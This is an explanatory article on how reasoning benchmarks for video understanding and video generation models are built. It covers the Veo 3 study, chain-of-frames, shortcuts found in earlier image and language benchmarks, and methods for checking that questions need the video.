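# Benchmarks for reasoning in video models: how they are built and what their scores measure

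## What video reasoning benchmarks test

A video reasoning benchmark is a set of test problems for AI models that work with video. Each problem has set criteria for a correct answer, and a model's score is the share of problems it gets right or an average of partial marks. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a model can keep track of objects, apply a rule over several steps or plan a route. These abilities are harder to test for than naming what is in a picture or producing attractive footage.

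### Two kinds of system

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. In a typical problem, the model gets a clip of someone hiding a ball under one of three cups and then shuffling the cups. It must choose whether the ball is now under the left, middle or right cup.

A video generation model produces a video from a text prompt, often with an image that serves as the first frame. In a reasoning benchmark, that video is the model's answer. For example, the model might get a picture of a 9×9 maze with a red dot at the start and a green dot at the goal, plus an instruction to slide the red dot along the white path to the green one without crossing a wall. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls understanding video "reading" and generating it "writing". *Hierarchical Denoising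 For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that a VLM works from a video that does not change, whereas a generator has to create the whole course of events, and an early mistake is hard to undo.

Both problems require spatiotemporal reasoning, meaning that the correct response depends on how things are arranged and how they change over time. In the cup clip, the change is in the input, and no single frame reveals the answer if the clip is well made. In the maze, the first frame contains all the information needed, and the change is in the response, which has to pass through a series of legal positions. A person could solve the same maze by drawing a line on paper, and *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns its maze task into a drawing task to test image models. A maze benchmark therefore tests reasoning over time only to the extent that it grades the frames between the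 first and the last.

Wu and colleagues distinguish coherence between neighbouring frames from consistency in the world that the frames depict, and a video can move smoothly without depicting a consistent world. In one failure that He and colleagues show, a second car appears while the first is driving through a maze.

### How a diffusion model makes a video

Most current generators are diffusion models. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Memento*, describe the usual procedure. For training, software compresses a real clip into an array of numbers that covers all its frames, and then blends the array with random noise. With σ as the noise level, between 0 and 1, the blend is

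(1 − σ) × clip + σ × noise

The model receives the blend, the noise level, the prompt and the first frame, and learns to predict "noise minus clip", the direction from the clean clip towards the noise. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise at σ = 1. At each denoising step, it takes the model's predicted direction, moves a little way in the opposite direction and lowers σ. After a few dozen steps, σ reaches 0 and a decoder turns the array into pictures.

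Two features of the procedure matter when interpreting the resulting video as reasoning. Every denoising step updates the entire clip, so no frame is finished before the others, and the network connects each frame to all the others, including later ones. In the maze video, the frame showing the dot at the goal forms at the same time as the frames showing the dot on its way there. Some newer generators instead produce the clip in order, a few frames at a time, but most benchmark results so far come from models that denoise all the frames together.

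### The Veo 3 study

Researchers at first judged video generators as tools for making content, by picture quality, realistic motion and fidelity to the prompt. Interest in testing them for reasoning grew rapidly from September 2025, when a Google DeepMind team published *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's Veo 3. Each time, the team gave Veo an image to use as the first frame and a written instruction, then examined the eight-second clip it returned. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that the team did not train the model for any of the tasks.

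The study covers 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 belong to a qualitative survey of 62 tasks, with twelve videos each, in which the team judged success by eye. The tasks include detecting edges, removing backgrounds, simulating a falling object, solving a small Sudoku and leading a mouse through a maze to its cheese. The other 17,640 videos belong to seven quantitative tasks, which are edge detection, segmentation (marking out each object in a picture), object extraction, image editing, maze solving (8,000 videos), completing a symmetrical pattern and completing a visual analogy. The team also ran Veo 2, the model's predecessor, on these seven tasks.

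Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to replace most specialised models in machine vision, as general models trained on huge amounts of text did in language processing. They concede that specialised vision models still beat Veo 3 at most specialised jobs. Their case rests on the range of tasks Veo 3 can do without being trained for them, and on how much it improved on Veo 2, which came out only about half a year earlier. For instance, Veo 2 failed at most of the small mazes that Veo 3 could solve.

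In their qualitative survey, Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and a rate close to one as a sign that the ability is reliable. By this standard, Veo 3 can pop numbered bubbles in numerical order, which it did about once in twelve tries. The quantitative tasks mostly use pass@k, the share of items that at least one of k attempts solves. Pass@k rises with k even for a model that guesses. In the object-extraction task, for example, the model has to line up between one and nine animals. A guess at the number is right one time in nine, so the chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is 1 − (8/9)^10, or about 69%. Veo 3 reached up to 93% on that task. Wiedemer and colleagues report the guessing rate alongside this score, which shows that the model did better than guessing, but by much less than 93% alone would suggest.

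Several benchmarks for generators followed. He et al. list TiVi-Bench, V-ReasonBench, MMGR and VBVR, which also provides a large collection of training examples. Their own benchmark, VGI-Bench, has 27 tasks and 810 items. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest of the video models they tested, with 51.0 out of 100.

The leading video models change quickly. In autumn 2026 they were MiniMax H3, FLUX 3 Max, Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and Wan 3.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models by blind votes between videos made from the same image. The margins between these five are within the voting error, and other rankings order the models differently. In mid-November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) put Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth on the video board of the voting site Arena. These votes measure which videos people prefer to watch, and the resulting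 order can differ from benchmark scores. Voters in the Artificial Analysis ranking slightly prefer Veo 3.1 to Kling 3.0, but Kling 3.0 scores 44.0 on VGI-Bench and Veo 3.1 only 32.0. Sora 2, which appears regularly in earlier benchmark tables, has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

### Chain-of-frames

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the frames of a generated video could serve the same purpose, since a video also moves forward by small changes. They call this chain-of-frames, and the idea is central to the field. In the maze, each frame moves the dot a little further, and its position in one frame limits where it can be in the next.

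The analogy fits diffusion models poorly. Once a language model writes a step, that step is fixed and later steps can build on it. When a video model denoises a whole clip at once, the frames that should show an intermediate result form at the same time as the frames that should depend on it. Tian and colleagues measured the effect by training open video models on tasks with a controlled number of dependent steps, keeping every clip at 193 frames. A model trained to add up numbers shown in its first frame was always right with two numbers, right 7% of the time with five, and never right with nine.

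They then changed the procedure to resemble a real chain. The model produced the video in short passes, each starting from the last frame of the one before, and learned to draw its running state into the picture, such as the sum so far or a trail through the maze cells already visited. With four dependent steps, average success over six tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.66. Drawing the state without separate passes gave 0.18, and separate passes without the drawn state gave 0.12. The models were fairly small and trained separately for each task and length, so these results are weak evidence of how a commercial generator would perform, but they suggest that an ordinary single pass lacks something that written steps give a language model.

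Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*. They decoded the model's provisional guess at the finished video after each denoising step. On maze problems, the early guesses show several routes at once, and all but one fade out over the following steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that any reasoning happens mainly across denoising steps, and they call this chain-of-steps. They also found that replacing all frames with noise at a single denoising step cut the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame with noise at every step did much less harm. This comparison is weaker evidence than the decoded mazes, because the first intervention wipes out the whole clip at once, while the second leaves every other frame intact for the model to use in repairing the damage.

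Researchers disagree about how much the later steps help. Wang and colleagues describe models that correct their own errors along the way. But when He and colleagues labelled the visible solution at successive checkpoints in four open models, it changed from wrong to right between any two checkpoints in fewer than 1% of cases. Changes from one wrong solution to another were common, at 24.8% between steps 10 and 20, and the solution mostly stayed the same after step 20. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of models, since Wang and colleagues mainly show a version of the open model Wan2.2 with extra training on reasoning tasks.

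If joint denoising is the obstacle, models that generate frames in sequence should do better on problems with many steps. *ViDecide* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Versions of a model that generated frames in sequence outperformed versions that denoised a fixed-length clip on every benchmark tried.

The frames of a generated video show a solution unfolding over time, but they do not necessarily show how the model arrived at it. A maze video in which the dot takes a legal path to the goal is a correct solution however the model produced it, but treating the video as evidence of step-by-step planning requires a further argument.

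### From a score to a claim about ability

Researchers call a single test case an item. It has four parts, which look different for the two kinds of system.

| Part | Question about a clip | Generated maze video |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The clip of the three cups | A picture of the 9×9 maze, used as the first frame |
| Instruction | "Which cup covers the ball?", with three options | Slide the red dot along the white path to the green dot; do not cross walls |
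| Reference answer | The correct option | The layout of the walls and the position of the goal, or a drawing of a valid path |
| Grader | A program that compares two letters | A program that traces the dot, a judge model (a VLM that grades the video) or a person |

Grading is trivial for the benchmarks in the left column but a research problem for those in the right column, because there are many ways for a video generator to solve a maze and even more ways to fail. In the Veo 3 study, a program tracks the red dot frame by frame and rejects the video if the dot jumps a wall or clips a boundary, or if the goal moves.

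Suppose a generator solves 60% of a set of 9×9 mazes. Whether this shows that it can plan a path depends on several things, including whether the grading was correct. A violation can be brief, so He and colleagues have their judge model check four frames a second, then recheck suspicious stretches at eight. A program that checks only the last frame would miss such a violation.

Another is that the model succeeded by using the ability in question. A shortcut is a way to score well without the ability a benchmark sets out to test, and most shortcuts arise here. In questions about clips, the wording of the options may hint at the answer, or one frame may be enough. If the cups in the example are transparent in the final frame, a model can answer without following the shuffle. In a maze video, the dot may pass through a wall and still reach the goal, or a new dot may appear there while the old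 one fades. Help can also come from outside the video model. Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo through a service that sends each prompt to a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's text before the generator receives it. They think the solutions to their Sudoku likely came from the rewriter. They treated the rewriter and generator as one system, but for the mazes and two other key tasks they also checked that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably find the solution from the picture alone.

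Benchmark items also have to represent reasoning beyond the specific tasks tested. Mazes are common on the internet, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them a commercial model met in training. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) say they can make no assumption about which tasks were in the training data, so they invented some of their tasks from scratch. Even if a model solves every new maze, that doesn't show that it can do other kinds of reasoning.

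Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a model may fail at one version of a task and manage another. A maze, for example, can be drawn as a black-and-white grid, a video game or a garden seen from above. When He and colleagues redrew some of their realistic scenes as line art, the ranking of the models changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Gemini Omni 1.1 made fewer errors on 9×9 hedge mazes when the prompt included solved examples. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. That is fair for items without shortcuts, but scores on items with shortcuts may just as well overstate the model's ability.

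## What earlier image and language benchmarks got wrong and how they were repaired

Image and language benchmarks let models take shortcuts years before anyone tested video models for reasoning. Some questions revealed their answers, and some pictures had regularities that nobody had controlled for. Models also memorised solutions or reached right answers through wrong steps. Researchers found repairs for all of these faults, but several became less effective as models improved.

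### Answers that the text gives away

VQA (visual question answering), one of the first large benchmarks of questions about photographs, has about 204,000 images and 614,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they mostly asked about things that were in them. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A model given only the questions scored 48.2%, while the best model given the images as well scored 60.4%.

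A question's wording could give away its answer. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. Evening out the answers across the whole dataset would not have removed this link, so Goyal and colleagues balanced each question separately. They showed a worker the 24 images most similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that sees only the question must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

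The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions (few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow), and for about 9% the new answer was the same as the old one. Still, the text-only model fell to 41.4% on the balanced set and the best model with pictures to 54.2%. After retraining on the balanced data they reached 43.0% and 59.1%, so the advantage of seeing the picture grew from 12 points to 16.

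Language researchers found a similar fault in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers were given a sentence and wrote a new one of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. It labelled 67% of them correctly, and about 53% in a later dataset, MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers' word choices often hinted at the label. For example, they often wrote contradictions using words like "nobody" and "nothing".

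Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sentences into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The strongest of three models that read both sentences scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test but only 72.7% on the part the classifier got wrong. They warned against simply deleting the easy sentences, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that one-sentence classifiers also succeed on sentences written by language models, and that clues learned from one language model's sentences carry over to another's.

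Some questions in MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with charts, maps and diagrams, can also be answered without the image. One question shows a cartoon about the Grange, an American farmers' organisation, and asks which group supported it most. A language model that knows the history can choose "Western farmers" without the cartoon. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the multiple-choice questions from MMMU's validation set without any images, and it answered 52.3% correctly.

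Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had by then rebuilt the benchmark as *MMMU-Pro*. They had four language models answer each question ten times without the image, and removed the questions that at least three of the models usually got right. They raised the number of options from four to ten, and made a second version of each question as a photo or screenshot with the text inside the picture. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the photos and screenshots.

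Going from four options to ten lowers a score partly by making lucky guesses rarer. If GPT-4o had known some of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, its score should have fallen from 64.7% to about 59%. It fell to 54.0%, which suggests that the model had also been using the options to find answers, perhaps by ruling out implausible ones.

This repair lasted less than two years. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave newer models the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions without images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 correctly, GPT-5.1 829 and Gemini 3 Pro 772, which is 45% to 50%. The paper describes the questions as having four options, which would put chance at 25% instead of about 13%, but the scores are far above either figure. The 2024 filter could remove only the questions that models of that time could guess. The newer models may also have memorized some of the questions,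 which are public, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt was enough to raise accuracy.

They also found that, in tests without images, GPT-5.1 mostly scored higher when given only the question than when told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. A benchmark builder who checks for shortcuts by asking a model to guess will therefore tend to miss some.

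Their own repair is to delete every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image, which leaves 428 of the 1,730 questions. On those, with the images restored, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81.0% to 72.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 68%. So the models do use the pictures. But the method also deletes good questions that a model happened to guess correctly, and the remaining set is a fair comparison only for the models used in the filtering.

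Brown and colleagues look for clues that a model could learn from the test itself. They train a small language model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, without images, and score it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question has a score. On CV-Bench, an image benchmark that builds its questions from templates, this raised the score from 47.3% to 60.3%. One reason was that in questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the right answer 60 times out of 64. On MMMU the training made little difference, so GPT-4o's success there probably comes from general knowledge. Benchmark builders can rebalance skewed answers, but they have to rewrite or drop questions that a model can answer from general knowledge.

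Some newer benchmarks publish the effect of removing the image alongside their main results. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that scores on its reference questions fall by 34 to 61 points without the image. The check covers only open models, and commercial ones may well be better at guessing. Builders of video question sets use the same check, removing the clip instead of the image.

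### Uncontrolled pictures

A question can depend on the picture and still not test the intended ability. Objects in photographs appear in typical places and colours, and a model can use those regularities to answer. CLEVR (Johnson et al., 2017) avoided them by using rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders instead of photographs. A program placed the objects, so the position, size, colour and material of each one were known.

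The program also wrote the questions, each as a chain of operations. To answer "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?", it finds the red sphere, collects the objects to its left, keeps the cubes and counts them. Johnson and colleagues could therefore compare models by the kind and number of operations each question required, and discard questions whose answers were too predictable. People scored 92.6%, the best model 68.5% and a text-only model 46.8%. Within a year, models designed for the task had passed the human score, but their results on these controlled images gave little indication of how well they would handle photographs.

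ARC, now called ARC-AGI, removes language and realistic objects. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARC Prize 2025*, each task shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, invented by a person, and requires only basic notions such as objects and counting. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, the organisers kept a task only if at least two untrained people could solve it. They also keep 120 tasks fully private for the final scoring of the yearly competition.

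The 2025 winner solved 24.03% of the private tasks. The December 2026 winner solved 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Commercial models have done about as well on tasks the organisers have not published. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

Competition entries run offline, so they cannot have memorised the private tasks. They can still prepare for the type of task, and the 2025 winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles for training. Some systems also check their own work while solving a task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents, built on an open model, that write programs to carry out the transformation, test them and revise the results. This system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning still depends on how well a model's training covered the subject.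 If they are right, a private test set, whether of these puzzles or of mazes, guards against memorised items but does not show how a model would do on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that carried its reasoning over between moves, but 70.3% in the organisers' standard set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. These scores measure a model together with the software around it, much as Veo's Sudoku results measure the generator together with its prompt rewriter.

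### Memorised and fragile solutions

By 2024, leading language models could solve nearly all of GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions, even though the reasoning required was the same. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

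GSM-Symbolic gave math word problems new names and numbers. In some problems it also added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average. The added sentence cut scores by up to 65 points. It was the main difficulty for the strongest models. GPT-4o, for example, lost less than a point from the new names and numbers alone.

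The leading models of late 2026 rarely fail such simple problems on a single try, and some researchers now measure how often they fail over many tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One prompt requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The study compares pass@4, which requires at least one success in four attempts, with pass^4, which requires all four to succeed. A model with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score 99.8% on pass@4 and 41% on pass^4.

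The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough for each group, but they averaged 85.8% when every attempt at every variant had to be right. The stricter score requires sixteen correct answers per group. A model with 97% accuracy would achieve this for only about 61% of the groups if its mistakes were random. The mistakes therefore cluster in particular groups, which suggests specific weaknesses more than bad luck.

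Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts, so their figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. Studies of video generators mostly report pass@k, which is a poor measure of a model's consistency.

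### Right answers from wrong steps

Mathematics benchmarks usually grade only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can earn full marks. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) had people check GSM8K solutions with correct final answers for reasoning errors. In the best earlier system, 14.0% of these solutions contained such errors. Feedback on individual steps during training helped reduce the rate to 3.4%.

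The gap can be much larger when a problem asks for a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to leading models, several of which did well in contests that require only a numerical answer, and had human graders mark the full arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%.

A stricter repair is to have the model write its proof in a formal language that a proof assistant such as Lean can check. The proof assistant rejects any wrong step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Kelly and colleagues mention a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among the recent achievements of AI.

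No such checker exists for ordinary written explanations about pictures, and a convincing explanation or description is weak evidence that a model used the picture. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without access to any X-ray, it scored higher on an unseen test than the leading image models, and more than ten points higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. In another test, they asked leading models about images that they had not supplied, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

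### What carries over to video

Most of these repairs transfer directly to questions about clips, because the model still chooses an option or writes a short answer. They transfer less directly to generated videos, because a grader has to examine images instead of comparing strings. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), the paper behind the VBVR benchmark, uses plain scenes made by programs, as CLEVR and ARC do, and its graders check positions, colours and paths against a known solution.

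Each attempt is also costly, and test sets tend to be small. The nine earlier video datasets that the VBVR paper lists have between 72 and 4,149 test items, and one well-known set, MME-CoF, has 120. If a model solves half of 120 items, the margin of error is about nine percentage points in either direction. Making four attempts at every item, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, would cost four times as much as making one. Clip length is another limit. Veo 3 returned eight-second clips in the tests by Wiedemer and colleagues, so a dot tracing a longer route through a maze has to move faster, whereas a language model can usually write more steps.

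Checking a model's steps is in one respect easier in video than in text. A written explanation may have little to do with how the model found its answer, but in a maze video the route is the answer, so any wall crossing is visible in the frames.

| Practice in image and language benchmarks | Does it carry over to generated video? | What it means for a 9×9 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the picture and see whether the score holds up | Partly, because a video generator's answer is not a choice among options | Ask a language model whether it can find the route from the prompt alone |
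| Pair similar inputs that have different answers | Yes | Use two mazes that differ by one wall and need different routes |
| Build scenes with a program | Yes, and it also supplies the correct solution for grading | Generate new mazes and store a valid route for each |
| Keep the test items private | Partly, because testers have to send the items to the company that runs a commercial model | Generate fresh mazes for each round of testing |
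| Change surface details and test again | Yes, at the cost of more videos | Redraw the same maze as a hedge garden or with other colours |
| Repeat each item and require consistent success | Yes, but the cost limits the number of attempts | Report how often all attempts succeed as well as whether any did |
| Match the response to an answer string | No | Trace the dot, or have a person or a judge model watch the video |
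| Lengthen the problem to make it harder | Only within the clip length | Longer routes force the dot to move faster |
| Check the steps as well as the answer | Yes, and the steps are visible | Look for wall crossings, jumps and a goal that moves |

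## Building question sets about videos and checking that the video is needed

Questions about video can have all the flaws of questions about photographs, and they may also be answerable from a single frame or from the frames in any order. To build a question set, researchers choose clips, write questions, and then either write answer options or leave the questions open-ended. Each step can give answers away, so researchers also need to test how much of the clip a model needs.

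### Choosing clips

Most question sets reuse existing footage, such as films, television series, instructional videos and clips that researchers labelled for other purposes. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) built the TVBench question set from the clips and labels of eight earlier datasets.

Models can answer questions about well-known footage from memory. MVBench, a widely used set of 20 tasks, includes questions about television series. One of these has an option that lists character names from *House*, so a model trained on material about the series can pick that option without the video. The problem is milder with ordinary footage. VSI-Bench has questions about the number, size and position of objects in videos of indoor scenes, and Brown and colleagues point out that a model can estimate a refrigerator's height from what it learned in training.

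Reuse also makes question sets less varied than they look. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and found that a tenth of the items used a video that also appeared in another benchmark. In 63 of the benchmarks, near-duplicate questions made up at least half of the items. They also estimated how many distinct items would give the same variety, treating two items as alike when both their clips and their questions were similar. A sample of 200 items typically had the variety of about 32 distinct ones. If those 200 items behaved like 32 independent questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% would grow from about 7 points to about 17.

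### Writing questions

MovieQA is an early set of five-option multiple-choice questions about 408 films. The question writers worked from Wikipedia plot summaries and did not watch the films. Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, trained word vectors on the same summaries. Word vectors are lists of numbers that lie close together for words that tend to occur together. Their program chose the option whose words lay closest to those of the question. When a question mentioned Chinese teams, for example, it chose "ping pong", because the two phrases appear close together in the summary of *Forrest Gump*. The program answered 49.9% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. It also ranked first in four of the five categories of the public leaderboard, including the one for models that used clips and subtitles.

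Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, objected that this was not a true text-only test because the summaries gave the program information about the films. They trained RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, only on questions and options, and it still answered 37.3% of the MovieQA questions correctly. It answered 48.9% correctly on TVQA, a set of questions that people wrote about television series after watching the clips. When RoBERTa saw only the options, it scored 34.2% on MovieQA and 46.6% on TVQA, so they provided most of the help.

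The habits of individual question writers were part of the cause. Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions from nine TVQA writers and tested it on questions from a tenth, repeating this for each of ten writers. In nine of the ten cases, it scored 2 to 21 points below the 50.6% it reached when all ten writers appeared in training. Yang and colleagues recommend putting different writers in the training and test sets, which helps only with models that train on the benchmark's own questions. Questions beginning with "why" and "how" were also easier to answer from text than those beginning with "who" or "where", by more than ten points on MovieQA. The questions that seem to need the most reasoning may therefore be the easiest to answer without the video, which is a problem for a reasoning benchmark.

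Writing questions from templates removes the habits of individual writers but can produce skewed answers. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". An ordinary text-only test can miss such patterns. Without video, the small language model Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, and 39.1% after Brown and colleagues trained it on the other questions in the set. A model under test never sees those answers, but it may train on similar questions from the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

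Language models now write many of the questions, often from a text description of the clip. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,023 questions that language models wrote about 94 clips from training videos for caregivers of people with dementia. The writing model worked from a record of each clip, based on the transcript and a description of the scene. It wrote 77.7% of the questions to require the frames in order, but only 34.8% did so in tests. Sheikholeslami and colleagues explain that questions written from a description of events can often be answered from text.

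Song and colleagues found in their audit that models could match the full-video score without seeing any frames on 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and on 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. They suspect the share rose because language models were used to write the questions. The audit did not compare sets written by people with sets written by models in the same period, so it shows only that newer sets are weaker.

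### Writing options or leaving the answer open

Wrong options are harder to write than right ones, because they have to be wrong about the clip but plausible to someone who hasn't seen it. For one MVBench task, ChatGPT was asked to write the opposite of the action in the clip, and some of the results were impossible, such as removing something into something. In another task, the subject of the question appeared only in the correct option. In the counting task, the options were sound, but "3" was the correct answer to 90 of 200 questions. Without the video, GPT-4o chose "3" 88 times and scored 44.0%, while the best video model scored 46.5%.

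Cores and colleagues repaired these faults in TVBench by building the options from events that occur in the clip. An MVBench question about a change of scene has the correct answer "From prison to the bus" and the wrong option "From work to the gym". The TVBench version has the wrong option "From the bus to prison", so the model has to identify which scene came first. They also balanced the correct answers in tasks with a fixed set of options and dropped the questions about television plots.

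*Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) includes among each question's options the wrong answer that seems most plausible from the question alone or from a short, striking part of the video. People then checked that the full video supports exactly one answer. The resulting set, S-MME, has 320 questions about videos that average 15 minutes. In an ordinary set, a model that relies on a shortcut gets some questions right by luck. In S-MME, the shortcut leads to a known wrong option, so researchers can tell from the error what went wrong.

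Even good answer options need shuffling. Song and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions with the options in eight different orders. On a typical benchmark, the model's answer changed for 37% of the items, although overall accuracy varied by only about five points.

Open-ended questions have no answer options, but someone has to judge whether each free-text answer is correct, and researchers usually use a language model for this. Cores and colleagues had Llama 3 answer MSRVTT-QA, an open-answer set, without the videos. Its accuracy was 23.9% when GPT-3.5 graded the answers and 47.8% when Llama 3 did. They suggest that a grader with the same biases as the answering model may accept its mistakes. In one case GPT-3.5 gave the highest mark to a general list of desert plants that had nothing to do with the clip. Both graders are old, and stronger ones probably make fewer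 such mistakes, but benchmark builders still have to check the grader against people. Open-ended questions can also give away their answers, as in one that asks for the colour of the trousers of a person wearing black clothes.

Numerical answers avoid both problems, because a program can give partial credit for a close estimate. VSI-Bench uses them for sizes and counts. However, Brown and colleagues found that an object's typical size was by far the best clue to its size in a given video. Dishwashers, for instance, barely vary in size, so asking how big one is hardly tests whether the model looked at it.

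### Running the same questions four times

To find out how much of the clip is needed, the builder runs a VLM on all the questions four times. In the first run, the model gets only the question and options. In the second, it also gets one frame. In the third, it gets all the sampled frames in random order, and in the fourth, the same frames in the correct order. The builder compares each score with chance, which is 25% for four options.

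Here is an example with invented counts, for a set of 200 four-option questions:

| Input | Correct answers (invented) | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50 | 25% | |
| No video | 84 | 42% | 17 points |
| One frame | 104 | 52% | 10 points |
| All frames, shuffled | 132 | 66% | 14 points |
| All frames, in order | 150 | 75% | 9 points |

The video-dependence gain is the score with video minus the score without it, which is 33 points in this example. The model beats chance by 50 points, of which 17 need no video and only 9 depend on the order of the frames. Reporting only the 75% and describing the set as a test of reasoning over time would claim much more than the questions support.

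The 9-point difference could be luck, and to judge that, the builder has to compare the model's answers question by question. Suppose the model got 26 questions right only with the frames in order and 8 right only with them shuffled. If order made no difference, these 34 questions would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 would occur about three times in a thousand. If the counts were 68 and 50, the difference would still be 18 questions, but luck would be a plausible explanation.

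Some papers report the share of the score that remains after shuffling, which in the example is 66 out of 75, or 88%. This overstates how much of the performance remains, because guessing alone would score 25, a third of the original score. Of the 50 points above chance, 41 remain, or 82%.

The text-only prompt should not say that the clip is missing, since Asadi and colleagues found that image models tend to score lower when told that the image is missing. The number of frames also affects the score, because a model that receives 32 frames of a long film may miss the moment needed to answer the question. Song and colleagues looked at 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, and more frames raised the score by at least five points on 18 of them.

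A builder can also use the four runs to label each question. Sheikholeslami and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on every question in each condition, with the options in a different order each time, and counted a condition as sufficient only if all five answers were correct. A random guesser would pass this test on a four-option question about once in a thousand tries. They labeled each question with the least input that was sufficient and discarded questions that GPT-4o could not answer even with the frames in order.

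### What the tests have found

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model on one random frame per video, then tested it on several frames without information about their order. It scored 43.1% on ActivityNet-QA, a set of open-ended questions about videos, ahead of earlier models trained on 5 frames per video (41.4%) and 640 frames per video (38.9%). A version that could use the order of four frames scored only 44.1%.

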